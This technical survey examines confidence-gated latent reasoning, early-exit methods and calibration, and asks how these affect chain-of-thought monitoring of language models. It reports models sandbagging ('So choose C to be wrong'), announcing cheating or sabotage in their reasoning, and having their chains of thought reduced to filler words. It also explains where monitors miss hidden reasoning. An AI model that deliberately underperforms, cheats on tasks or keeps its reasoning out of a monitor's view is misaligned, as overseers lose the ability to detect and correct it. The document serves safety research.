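# Confidence-gated reasoning and chain-of-thought oversight

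## Written reasoning, unwritten reasoning and the monitor that reads the text

In confidence-gated reasoning, a language model's confidence determines at each step whether the next piece of reasoning is written as text or stays inside the model as a list of numbers. Chain-of-thought oversight means reading a model's written reasoning to catch misbehaviour. Confidence gating removes some of the text that this oversight relies on. How much that matters depends on what a written step does for the model and what a reader can learn from it.

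### One step of a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token in the text so far into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using the vectors at that position and the ones before it. The vector at a given position and layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the top layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The program running the model picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

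Picking a single token discards information. If the distribution puts 0.4 on "add", 0.35 on "subtract" and 0.25 on "divide", and the model picks "add", the next step receives the same token it would have received if "add" had a probability of 0.99. Later positions can still attend to the hidden states behind the pick, so the loss is not total. But each layer can use only what lower layers produced, so attention cannot carry the top layers' results back to the bottom layers.

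When a model writes a token, that token becomes input to the first layer of the next pass. If the upper layers have computed 17 × 6 = 102, writing "102" makes that result available to every layer of the next pass. A model with 60 layers can chain at most 60 layers of dependent computation before it has to write a token, and after writing it has 60 more. The reasoning a model writes before its answer is its chain of thought (CoT), and it helps on hard problems in large part because it feeds intermediate results back through all the layers.

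The next-token distribution also gives a rough measure of the model's confidence. The usual summary is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when one token holds most of the probability and high when many tokens share it. Using natural logarithms, the distribution (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) has an entropy of about 0.39 nats, while (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) has an entropy of about 1.08 nats, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens.

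An explicit step commits to a written token. A latent step instead passes its result to the next step as a vector, which may be a blend of token vectors or a hidden state fed straight back in. The vector can keep "subtract" and "divide" available alongside "add". It enters the first layer of the next pass, as a token would, but leaves no written text.

A gate is the rule or trained component that chooses between a written step and a latent one. The simplest gates compare entropy with a threshold. A threshold of 0.7 nats separates the two distributions above. Some gates are designed to take the latent step when the model is unsure, and others when it is confident.

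### Why overseers read the chain of thought

The standard case for reading along comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper whose signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They describe a CoT monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning, together with other relevant information, and flags what looks suspicious or harmful. Someone can then block the response, replace it with a safer action or look into it further. (A person reading the text can do the same job, only more slowly.)

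Their main argument is that models need written reasoning for hard enough tasks. Serious harms such as a sophisticated cyberattack probably take planning, planning takes working memory, and in a standard transformer (the architecture behind nearly all frontier models) any long enough chain of serial steps has to pass through the written text. The chain of thought for such tasks therefore contains information that the model is actually using. Although that information could in principle be in a private code, models learn from human text and in practice keep using words roughly as people do.

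The second argument, from propensity, is that models tend to think aloud even when they don't need to. Developers train reasoning models mostly by rewarding the final answer, without directly grading the reasoning, so the reasoning can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before cheating on a task or sabotaging it. They admit that nobody knows how often models wrote such things because they needed to and how often out of habit. The difference matters because further training can change a habit.

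The position paper acknowledges gaps in both arguments. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Even on a hard task, the visible part of the reasoning could be harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations.

The paper also warns about new architectures that reason in a continuous latent space. Such models might not need to put any of their thoughts into words, and would then lose the safety advantage altogether. The necessity argument depends on text being the only route from the top of the stack back to the bottom, and a latent step opens another. Propensity does not help at such a step either, because the gate prevents the model from writing out its reasoning there, even if it tends to do so. The monitor can read only what the model writes in its explicit steps. A confidence-gated model is therefore a hybrid of latent and visible reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues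 list as an open research question whether such hybrids could preserve partial monitorability.

So far the issue concerns research models. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what the leading developers had disclosed up to October 2026 and found no frontier model confirmed to use latent reasoning. They describe CoT monitoring as depending on five linked conditions: the chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be readable, it must reflect the actual computation, the monitor must catch the harm, and the text must add something to what the model's actions already reveal. A latent step undermines the first condition, and they expect a full shift to latent reasoning to make the other four fail too.

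### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of a model's actions, such as whether the model is acting harmfully. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model. If a model writes an honest account in French and the monitor can't read French, the model is unmonitorable for that monitor, even though the account contains all the information. A claim about monitorability needs to specify both the behaviour and the monitor.

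The hard part of scoring the monitor is knowing the right answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the work, describes 13 evaluations, run across 24 environments, that establish the right answer in three ways.

*Intervention tests* change one thing in the input and look for a change in behaviour. In the standard example, experimenters add a line to a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor favours answer D. If the model then picks D more often, the hint must have caused the difference, and the monitor should find signs of its influence in the reasoning. In one variant, experimenters tell the model that it will not be deployed if it displays advanced knowledge, then check whether the monitor notices deliberate wrong answers. In this variant, one model wrote "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."

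*Process tests* use problems that can be solved in only a few ways. For a physics question about the speed of a muon, experts listed three: the invariance of the spacetime interval, the Lorentz factor, and time dilation combined with hyperbolic identities. A model that gets the right answer almost certainly used one of them, and the monitor has to find it in the text.

*Outcome-property tests* use tasks where the outcome itself shows that the model cheated. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the unit tests pass, the model has tampered with something. The monitor sees the reasoning, the actions or both, and has to determine whether the model cheated.

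The score multiplies two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it does not flag. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Coin-flipping gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and flagging everything gives 1 × 0 = 0. Guan and colleagues chose this product over more familiar measures because models differ in how often they misbehave. For a monitor with both rates at 0.99, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.99 when half the runs are bad and about 0.66 when one run in a hundred is. The product is 0.98 in both cases.

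Two of the test types need adjustments. Process tests have no clean negatives, since a model can take a valid route and still make an arithmetic error, so their score is the TPR alone. In intervention tests, some models would have picked D even without the hint. Suppose a model guesses D 25% of the time without the hint and gives D 85% of the time with it. The hint's measured effect is 0.60, so at least 0.60 / 0.85, or about 71%, of the D answers in the hinted runs are due to the hint. A monitor that flags at least 71% of all the D answers in those runs gets full credit for sensitivity, and one that flags 35% gets about half. This standard is lenient. If the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, which also gives 85%, a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get full credit.

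Small samples also distort the scores. In April 2026 the team released most of the datasets and the scoring code, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described a correction to the method. The original method kept every question on which the hint seemed to have a positive effect, but with 30 runs per condition such an effect can appear by chance. The new method uses 60% of the runs to check that the effect is larger than noise and computes the score on the rest. An apparent drop in monitorability late in one training run turned out to be an artefact, because the model had mostly stopped underperforming on purpose and there was little left to detect.

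Guan and colleagues found most frontier models of 2025 fairly monitorable, though far from perfectly so. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. They treat the action-only score as a baseline for how much monitorability would remain if chains of thought disappeared. In one experiment, they rewarded a model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chain of thought shrank sharply, to single filler words such as "Weasel" later in training, and the evaluation suite detected the drop in monitorability.

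OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on the same suite, the model has lower CoT monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap comes from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so, that leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. In several environments, the gap largely closes when chains of equal length are compared. It remains in two others. One tests destructive actions, and in the other a patient's own opinion sways the model's diagnosis while the reasoning presents what looks like an independent rationale.

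It is plausible that gated models are harder to oversee because they write less text, but these results don't show how much harder. A gate removes particular steps based on confidence instead of shortening reasoning evenly, and the length comparisons don't indicate whether those are the steps a monitor needs.

### Faithful traces and monitorable traces

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, which is a different property from monitorability. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete and so not fully faithful, but any monitor that can do basic multiplication can follow it. Guan and colleagues care about faithfulness only so far as it affects monitoring, since full faithfulness is more than a monitor needs and very hard to measure. In gated reasoning,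 likewise, a skipped step does not hinder monitoring if the monitor could have filled it in, but it may hinder monitoring a great deal if that step led the model to cheat.

Reasoning can also be faithful without being monitorable. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a model analyse code for security flaws. They found a direction in its hidden states associated with identifying a vulnerability. Suppressing that direction changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This suggests that the stated reasoning had some connection to the answer, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.051). A jury of three language models then graded the analyses, given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. Its grades matched the human labels 42% of the time,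 while always giving the most common label would have matched 53%. In one case, all three models accepted an overflow that could not occur. The result shows that a monitor can fail even when it has the relevant text, but it should not count against CoT monitoring in general, because judging technical correctness is harder than spotting a stated intention to cheat.

In the second study, a monitor correctly identified the cases in which an appeal to authority had changed a model's answer, but a rule based only on the final answer did equally well. Seven attempts to isolate a compact mechanism behind the changed answers all failed.

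The decisive information is sometimes missing from the text even without a gate. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open-weight reasoning models that had followed misleading hints. When the reasoning acknowledged the hint, the answer shown to the user omitted it 55.4% of the time, so a monitor that read only answers would have missed those acknowledgments. In 11.8% of all cases where a hint influenced the model, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint.

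## Early exit and the reliability of confidence signals

Gates between written and latent steps are recent, but they combine the older ideas that a network should use more computation on hard inputs than on easy ones and that an internal value can indicate when it has done enough. Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on early-exit methods, which stop partway through the network's layers or its chain of thought. Those tests are the main evidence on how reliable a gate's confidence signal is.

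### Learned halting

An ordinary network does the same amount of computation for every input of a given size. Recurrent networks read a sequence item by item and carry a state forward. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a method, ACT, that lets such a network update its state several times before it moves to the next item. After each update n, an extra output unit produces a halting value h(n) between 0 and 1. The network stops at the first step N where the sum of these values reaches 1 − ε, with ε = 0.01. The final output is an average of the outputs at all N steps, weighted by their halting values, except that the last step's weight is the remainder, R = 1 − (h(1) + … + h(N−1)), so that the weights sum to 1.

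Suppose the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running totals are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2, so the network stops after the third update and weights the three outputs by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

Without a penalty for time, the network would keep updating for as long as it could, since extra steps help it avoid errors. Graves therefore added a penalty of τ × (N + R), summed over the items in the sequence, to the training loss. In the example, N + R is 3.2. The constant τ sets how much error is acceptable to save a step.

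In one test, parity, the network had to determine whether a vector of 64 elements contained an odd number of ones. Without ACT it got almost 40% wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. With ACT and τ at 0.03 or below, the mean error was under 5%. ACT did not greatly improve character-by-character prediction of Wikipedia text, but the network spent more steps on spaces between words and ends of sentences, where the next character is harder to predict.

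Graves found the results quite sensitive to τ and saw no obvious way to choose it. He also described how, when he penalised the expected number of steps instead of the total, networks set the first halting value just under the threshold, kept computing with almost no added penalty, and made the final vectors so large that they still dominated the average. Training a gate to save computation can therefore produce one that reduces the measured penalty without reducing the computation.

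Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, made halting probabilistic. At step n the network outputs λ(n), the probability of halting now given that it has not halted yet. The overall probability of halting at step n is then

p(n) = λ(n) × (1 − λ(1)) × … × (1 − λ(n−1)).

The same three numbers, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, now give 0.30, 0.35 and 0.14, which leaves 0.21 for later steps. At each step, the trained network randomly samples whether to halt. When it halts, it returns only that step's output instead of an average. The training loss is the expected error, Σ p(n)L(n), plus a penalty for deviating from a geometric distribution whose mean is a rough guess at the right number of steps.

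That guess is easier to set than τ. On parity, a network with a prior of ten steps settled at about three, and it failed only when the prior was roughly one step. PonderNet also did better than ACT on inputs harder than those in training. After training on vectors with 1 to 48 elements, it was almost perfect on 49 to 96, using about five steps, while ACT stayed at chance. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks, PonderNet needed 1,658 steps, against 10,161 for a looped transformer (one that reruns the same layers) with ACT.

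Researchers later applied learned halting to large language models. In *Learning to Ponder* (2025), each extra step adds a steering vector (a chosen direction in the space of hidden states) to the model's current hidden state without producing any text, and a small controller determines when to stop.

Training shapes the halting value in ACT and the λ in PonderNet to trade error against computation time. They are not estimates of the chance that the answer is right, and any resemblance to confidence is a by-product of that training.

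### CALM: stopping partway up the stack

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM; Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) uses an explicit confidence score to decide how many layers to run for each output token. Its main model was an eight-layer T5, which has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that generates the output. Normally every output token passes through all eight decoder layers. CALM turns the hidden state after each decoder layer into a provisional next-token distribution and computes a confidence score. As soon as the score reaches a threshold λ, the model outputs the provisional top token and skips the remaining layers.

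Schuster and colleagues tried three confidence scores. The *softmax response* is the gap between the two highest probabilities in the provisional distribution. *Hidden-state saturation* is the cosine similarity between the hidden states after the current layer and the previous one. A value near 1 means the current layer changed little. The *early-exit classifier* is a linear model trained to predict from the hidden state whether the provisional top token is the one the full stack of layers would choose.

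All three aim at agreement with the full model. If the full model is wrong, a perfect early exit reproduces its mistake sooner.

When a model skips layers for one token, later tokens still need to attend to the hidden states it never computed. CALM fills these in by copying the exit layer's state to the layers above. To measure how much harm this does, Schuster and colleagues ran an oracle that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the final layer's. It used 1.53 layers per token on average and scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference summaries, against 38.32 for the full model. Copying states therefore barely lowers the score, and the difficulty is finding a confidence score that comes close to the oracle.

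Errors near the start of an output do more damage because all later tokens build on them. CALM can therefore lower its confidence threshold as generation proceeds, using 0.9λ + 0.1·exp(−kt/M) for token t, where M is the maximum output length and k controls how fast the threshold decays.

The choice of λ is the most careful part of the method. The user picks a tolerance δ for the average dissimilarity between early-exit outputs and full outputs, and a probability ε of breaking that tolerance. The procedure, based on a statistical framework named Learn then Test, goes as follows:

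1. List candidate thresholds from strict to loose.
2. For the strictest, generate outputs for n calibration prompts with and without early exit, and compute the average dissimilarity E.
3. Compute p = exp(−2n × max(0, δ − E)²). This bounds the chance of seeing an average as low as E if the true average were above δ.
4. If p is at most ε, accept the threshold and test the next looser one. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold accepted. If even the strictest fails, run the full model.

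With 500 prompts, δ = 0.10 and ε = 0.05, a threshold of 0.95 might give an average dissimilarity of 0.01. Then p is about 0.0003, and the threshold passes. If the average is 0.03 at 0.90, p is about 0.007, which also passes. If the average is 0.05 at 0.85, it is only half the tolerance, but p is about 0.08. This is above ε, so 500 prompts aren't enough to rule out luck, and the procedure returns 0.90. CALM itself uses a somewhat tighter bound than this formula. Trying several thresholds does not inflate the error probability, because the order of tests is fixed in advance and testing ends at the first failure.

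This version needs no labelled data. A second version uses reference answers and bounds how much worse the early-exit outputs score than the full ones. Both guarantees concern averages and assume that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, so a threshold set on news summaries has no guarantee on legal questions.

With δ = 0.25 and the softmax response, the model used 2.62 layers per token on summarisation, 1.76 on translation and 1.03 on question answering, with estimated speed-ups of 2.6, 2.8 and 1.9 times. Hidden-state saturation barely helped on summarisation, where the model still ran 7.97 of 8 layers. The softmax response requires computing a distribution over the whole vocabulary after every layer, which roughly doubled the decoder's total arithmetic on summarisation, although the model still finished sooner on parallel hardware.

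A year later, *Fast and Robust Early-Exiting Framework for Autoregressive Language Models* (2023) replaced the fixed threshold with one that the system re-estimates while it generates. The system collects confidence scores for tokens where the shallow and full models agreed and for tokens where they disagreed, fits a distribution to each group, and picks the lowest threshold at which agreement is likely enough.

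CALM leaves a chain-of-thought monitor with as much text as before, since the model still writes every token, whereas ending the chain of thought early leaves the monitor with less text.

### Stopping a chain of thought

Reasoning models often keep reasoning after they have reached the answer. In *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (DEER), Yang, Si and colleagues (2025) stopped a 14-billion-parameter model's chains of thought at various points on 30 competition problems from AIME 2024. For about 75% of the problems, stopping at some early point gave the right answer, and for 36.7%, stopping in the first half of the chain was enough. The model got a few problems right only when it was stopped early, because it otherwise went on to change its correct answer to a wrong one.

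DEER looks for such points while the model is writing. When the model produces a word that marks a change of direction, usually "Wait", DEER replaces it with a prompt for the final answer. The model writes a trial answer, and DEER averages the highest probability at each token of that answer. If the average exceeds 0.95, DEER inserts the marker that ends the thinking phase, and the model writes its conclusion. Otherwise, DEER discards the trial answer and the reasoning resumes.

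Yang and colleagues reported chains of thought 31% to 43% shorter and accuracy 1.7 to 5.7 points higher on four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the version published in 2026, covering 11 models and 10 benchmarks, they reported reductions in length of 19.1% to 80.1% and accuracy gains of 0.3% to 5.0%.

The early accuracy gains are probably due in part to weak baselines. Yang and colleagues reported that the 7-billion-parameter model without early exit scored 24.8% on GPQA Diamond, a four-option science test, which is about what guessing would give. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) got 49.0% from the same model on the same test in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*. Yang and colleagues had capped outputs at 16,384 tokens and always chosen the most probable token. They show one chain that kept rechecking itself and never answered, and stopping such a chain early can only help.

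In the reruns by Min and colleagues, DEER on that model matched full reasoning (57.9% against 58.0% on average over five benchmarks) and used 21.5% fewer tokens. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama-Nemotron model, it scored about three points lower than full reasoning and generated 30.7% more tokens. Each failed check adds the tokens of a trial answer, and these accumulate on hard questions.

Min and colleagues proposed PUMA, which prompts the model for a trial answer only when its reasoning has begun to repeat itself. A small embedding model flags repetition by comparing each step with the previous one. PUMA stops the reasoning only if the trial answer has confidence above 0.98 and the next flagged step gives the same answer with no material drop in confidence. It saved an average of 26.2% of tokens across five models while preserving accuracy.

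### What each signal measures

Early-exit methods and latent gates draw on the same few quantities.

| Signal | What it measures | What it is blind to |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How widely probability spreads over all possible next tokens | Whether the alternatives differ in meaning |
| Top probability | The share held by the leading token | How the rest divides among rivals |
| Margin | The leading token's advantage over the runner-up | Everything below second place |
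| Change between layers | Whether further layers still alter the hidden state | Whether the settled state is right |
| Correctness probe | A trained classifier's estimate, from hidden states, that the current answer is right | Whatever its training data lacked |

Top probability, margin and entropy can rank the same distributions differently. Suppose one distribution is split evenly between two tokens, and another gives 0.5 to one token and 0.01 to each of fifty others. The top probability is 0.5 in both. The margin is 0 in the first and 0.49 in the second, so the first looks less certain by margin. But the first looks more certain by entropy, which is 0.69 nats compared with 2.65 for the second.

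A bigger problem for a gate is that uncertainty about the next word differs from uncertainty about the answer. A model may assign similar probabilities to "so" and "therefore" when the choice doesn't affect the answer. It may also write the last line of a calculation with near-certainty after setting up the wrong equation, because that line follows obviously from the equation. SwiReasoning switches between written and latent steps based on next-token entropy, which mixes both kinds of uncertainty.

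DEER comes closer to measuring doubt about the answer by having the model produce a trial answer. The entropy method that *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) compares with DEER also uses a trial answer, and stops when its average entropy drops below a threshold. But both methods average over tokens, which can hide uncertainty about the token that matters. Suppose a 20-token answer has one critical token with probability 0.3 and nineteen routine ones with probability 0.999. The arithmetic mean is 0.964, which passes DEER's threshold. The geometric mean, which PUMA uses, is 0.941, which would not. Yang and colleagues encountered this problem with code, where long stretches of fixed syntax raised the average.

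A correctness probe needs no trial answer. Researchers take hidden states from many partial chains, label each by whether the answer at that point was right, and train a small classifier on them. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses a related probe to predict the correct multiple-choice option from DeepSeek-R1's hidden states. The probe's confidence closely tracked the accuracy of answers forced at the same point. Stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, kept 97% of the original performance and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% and saved half the tokens. This is the most encouraging result for confidence signals here, though choosing among a few listed options is easier than judging a proof or a plan.

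### Calibration and how to measure it

A confidence signal is calibrated if it matches the rate of being right: among all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% should be correct. The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

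ECE = Σ (n(b) / n) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|.

Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Above 0.9 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.130 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.185, but only the last row matters for a gate that acts when confidence is above 0.9. The gate's designer would expect an error rate of 4%, but the actual rate would be 30%.

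A low ECE does not guarantee a useful gate either. The model in the example is right 62% of the time. If it reported a confidence of 0.62 for every answer, its ECE would be zero, but a gate could not use that confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. A gate needs confidence scores that are calibrated and that also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

The usual fix for overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the model's token scores by a constant T before the softmax, p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with T chosen to fit labelled examples. A T above 1 flattens the distribution. If there are two options and their scores differ by 3, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2.

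With two answer options, temperature scaling doesn't change how questions rank by confidence, so a threshold of 0.82 after scaling selects the same cases as 0.95 before it. With a full vocabulary, the ranking can shift somewhat. Scaling makes a threshold interpretable but does little to help separate right answers from wrong ones, and a temperature fitted on algebra may be wrong for chemistry.

### How well calibrated are reasoning models?

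Min and colleagues came close to measuring the reliability that a gate depends on. They took full chains from five models on five benchmarks, obtained a trial answer at every step, and found the first step at which confidence, computed as a geometric mean, exceeded 0.95. The trial answer at that step was wrong in 44% of cases on average, ranging from 28% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, to 61% on the harder AIME 2025. With a calibrated signal, it would have been wrong in less than 5% of cases.

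In 42% of those failures, the full chain went on to reach the right answer. Together, the two averages imply that very roughly one exit in five would have lost a correct answer. Agreement between successive answers was a less reliable signal. When a model had given the same trial answer three times in a row, that answer was wrong 64% of the time. A model can repeat a wrong answer for several steps while it is still working on the problem.

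These figures overstate how badly DEER does in practice. DEER checks only at words like "Wait", whereas Min and colleagues checked at every step, and each extra check is another chance for a false exit. If a wrong answer has a 3% chance of scoring above the exit threshold at each check, and the checks are independent, then the chance of at least one false exit over 20 checks is 1 − 0.97^20, or 46%. A confidence signal could therefore be well calibrated at any given step and still be much too high at the first step where it crosses the threshold.

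Reinforcement learning may contribute to the overconfidence. Suppose the evidence gives option A a probability of 0.7 and option B a probability of 0.3, and let p be the probability the model gives to A. Training on text prediction minimises −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7, so the model does best when its probability matches the evidence. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer maximises 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. This favours complete commitment to the likelier option and gives the model no incentive to keep its probabilities calibrated.

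The measurements are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) reports that DEER's developers found the Qwen3 reasoning models overconfident in their trial answers and added a second condition, that the model must itself produce the end-of-thinking marker after the trial answer. On MATH-500, that condition alone gave higher accuracy than the confidence score alone. So training may make the probabilities less reliable and still teach the model reasonably well when to stop. But Qwen3 differs from the distilled DeepSeek models in many ways besides reinforcement learning, and Min and colleagues found a lower failure rate for the Qwen3 model (38.5%) than for two of the three DeepSeek models. Settling the question would require measuring one model's calibration before and after its reinforcement learning.

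The evidence on unfamiliar and difficult tasks is firmer. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trains a module to predict the best exit point from hidden states. The module's confidence jumps sharply at the right place on MATH-500 and HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, but not in examples from AIME 2025 and GPQA. On GPQA the module tended to exit late, which wastes tokens but is otherwise safe.

In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that the early-exit method TERMINATOR eliminated one model's accuracy gain from reasoning. They compared ten methods on five newer models, recording each model's full chain of thought once and applying every method to that recording. After they retrained TERMINATOR on competition mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter model using it scored 28.6% on mathematics and science tests, compared with 74.9% with full reasoning and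 29.7% with no reasoning.

### A fixed threshold on an unreliable signal

In the same audit, Nguyen and colleagues ran DEER on many models with its default settings, apart from a slightly lower threshold and longer trial answers for code. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to full reasoning.

| Model | Maths and science | Code | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
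| Gemma 4 E4B | −1.7 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −5.1 | +1.8 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −11.6 | −5.4 | −10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −8.1 | −8.5 | −5.4 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | −3.4 | −1.7 | +2.5 |

A threshold that barely lowers one model's score lowers another's by more than ten points. On the factual tests, Qwen3.5-4B did worse with DEER (46.5%) than when it answered with no reasoning (52.4%). Miscalibration is probably not the only cause, since models also differ in how they react to a forced stop. None of the ten methods was best in every case. In maths and science, PUMA lost 2.5 points on gpt-oss-20b and 15.1 on Qwen3.5-4B.

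Raising the confidence threshold doesn't necessarily help. Min and colleagues varied it from 0.93 to 0.97 for one model on two hard benchmarks and found no setting that was both safe and efficient. Waiting longer can also lose a correct answer. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often later attempts failed after an earlier exit had given the right answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate was 1.4% on grade-school arithmetic problems and 13.3% on GPQA.

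When a gate chooses between written and latent steps, miscalibration also changes how much of the reasoning a monitor can read. Suppose the gate switches to latent steps whenever confidence exceeds 0.9. An overconfident model exceeds that threshold on more steps, so fewer are written, and the model is wrong on the extra unwritten steps more often than the threshold implies. If the gate instead switches to latent steps when the model is unsure, overconfidence leads to more written steps. The size of either effect is uncertain because the measurements above are of confidence in answers, while many gates use confidence in the next token.

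Several groups have returned to CALM's approach of attaching a statistical guarantee to the threshold. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) treats stopping a chain of thought as the same problem as choosing an exit layer, and adds a rule for giving up when confidence stops rising. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) averages predictive entropy over intermediate answers and looks for the point where it shifts, with a provable limit on false alarms.

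*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) replaces the calibration set with an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often it is checked. The policy can also abstain and hand the question to a fallback. Under their assumptions, methods of this kind can control how often a gate errs, but they can't make a weak signal informative. Methods that do rely on a calibration set also lose their guarantee when the questions differ from those in the set.

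Nguyen and colleagues found that forcing a model to end its thinking phase early does not always stop it from reasoning. At early exits, Qwen3.5-4B showed signs of continuing to reason inside its answer in nearly half of cases, while gpt-oss-20b almost never did. A monitor that reads only the thinking phase would miss reasoning in the answer.

They also had another language model score, from 10 to 100, how well the retained reasoning supported the final answer. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, *correct* answers scored at least 9.8 points lower after early exit than after full reasoning, for every model and method they scored. Stopping early doesn't account for the whole shortfall, since full chains sometimes lacked a sufficient derivation too. The scores also apply only to the visible argument, which may not be the computation that produced the answer.

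## What replaces the token in a latent step

In a latent step, the model takes as its next input either a blend of token vectors or its own hidden state. A related design keeps the tokens but runs the layers several times before producing each one. The designs differ in how much training they need and in what an observer can record.

### Soft embeddings

The simplest replacement is an average of token vectors. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, weight each token's input vector e(v) by its probability p(v) and feed the sum into the next pass:

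e = Σ p(v) × e(v).

A latent step replaces the token with a soft embedding, which is the average of the token vectors weighted by their probabilities. Suppose token vectors had two numbers instead of thousands, with "add" at (1, 0), "subtract" at (0, 1) and "divide" at (1, 1). If their probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the soft embedding is (0.4 + 0.25, 0.35 + 0.25) = (0.65, 0.60), whereas an ordinary step that picks "add" would pass on (1, 0). In practice the method keeps only the most probable tokens, usually 10 or 15, and rescales their weights to sum to 1. If it kept only "add" and "subtract" here, their weights would be 0.53 and 0.47, and the soft embedding would be (0.53, 0.47).

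The model reasons this way until the marker that ends the thinking phase becomes the most probable token, and then writes its answer in ordinary tokens.

Zhang and colleagues justify the blend as a shortcut for computing the probability of an answer. The exact probability is a sum over possible next tokens, Σ p(t)f(t), where p(t) is the probability of token t and f(t) is the probability of the answer if the model continues from t. Soft Thinking evaluates the model once, at the average input, instead of computing the sum. The two are equal if f is linear, which a deep network is not.

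The method needs no training, but models aren't trained on blended inputs and can end up repeating themselves endlessly. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues added Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning once entropy has stayed below a threshold for a set number of steps. Cold Stop raised the accuracy of the reasoning model QwQ-32B on AIME 2024 from 73.3% to 83.3%.

An observer can log the token weights at every latent step, and these fully determine the vector that the step feeds forward. Printing the highest-weighted token at each step gives readable text. For 43 × 34, the printed trace was a normal worked solution of 96 tokens, compared with 157 for ordinary reasoning. How accurately the trace reflects the model's reasoning depends on how much the model uses the other tokens in the blend.

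### Do models use the blend?

When a model is given a soft embedding, which blends several tokens, it mostly follows only the top-weighted one. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on competition mathematics. At steps with a soft embedding, they ran the model on the blend, on its top token alone and on its second token alone. The blend produced nearly the same prediction as the top token, and often an almost completely different one from the second token. They also built blends with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and decoded the hidden states layer by layer. Both continuations were visible in the first two or three layers, after which the second faded.

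The result resembles greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. The table gives average accuracy (%) on eight mathematics, science and coding tests.

| Model | Sampled tokens | Greedy tokens | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0 | 76.9 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

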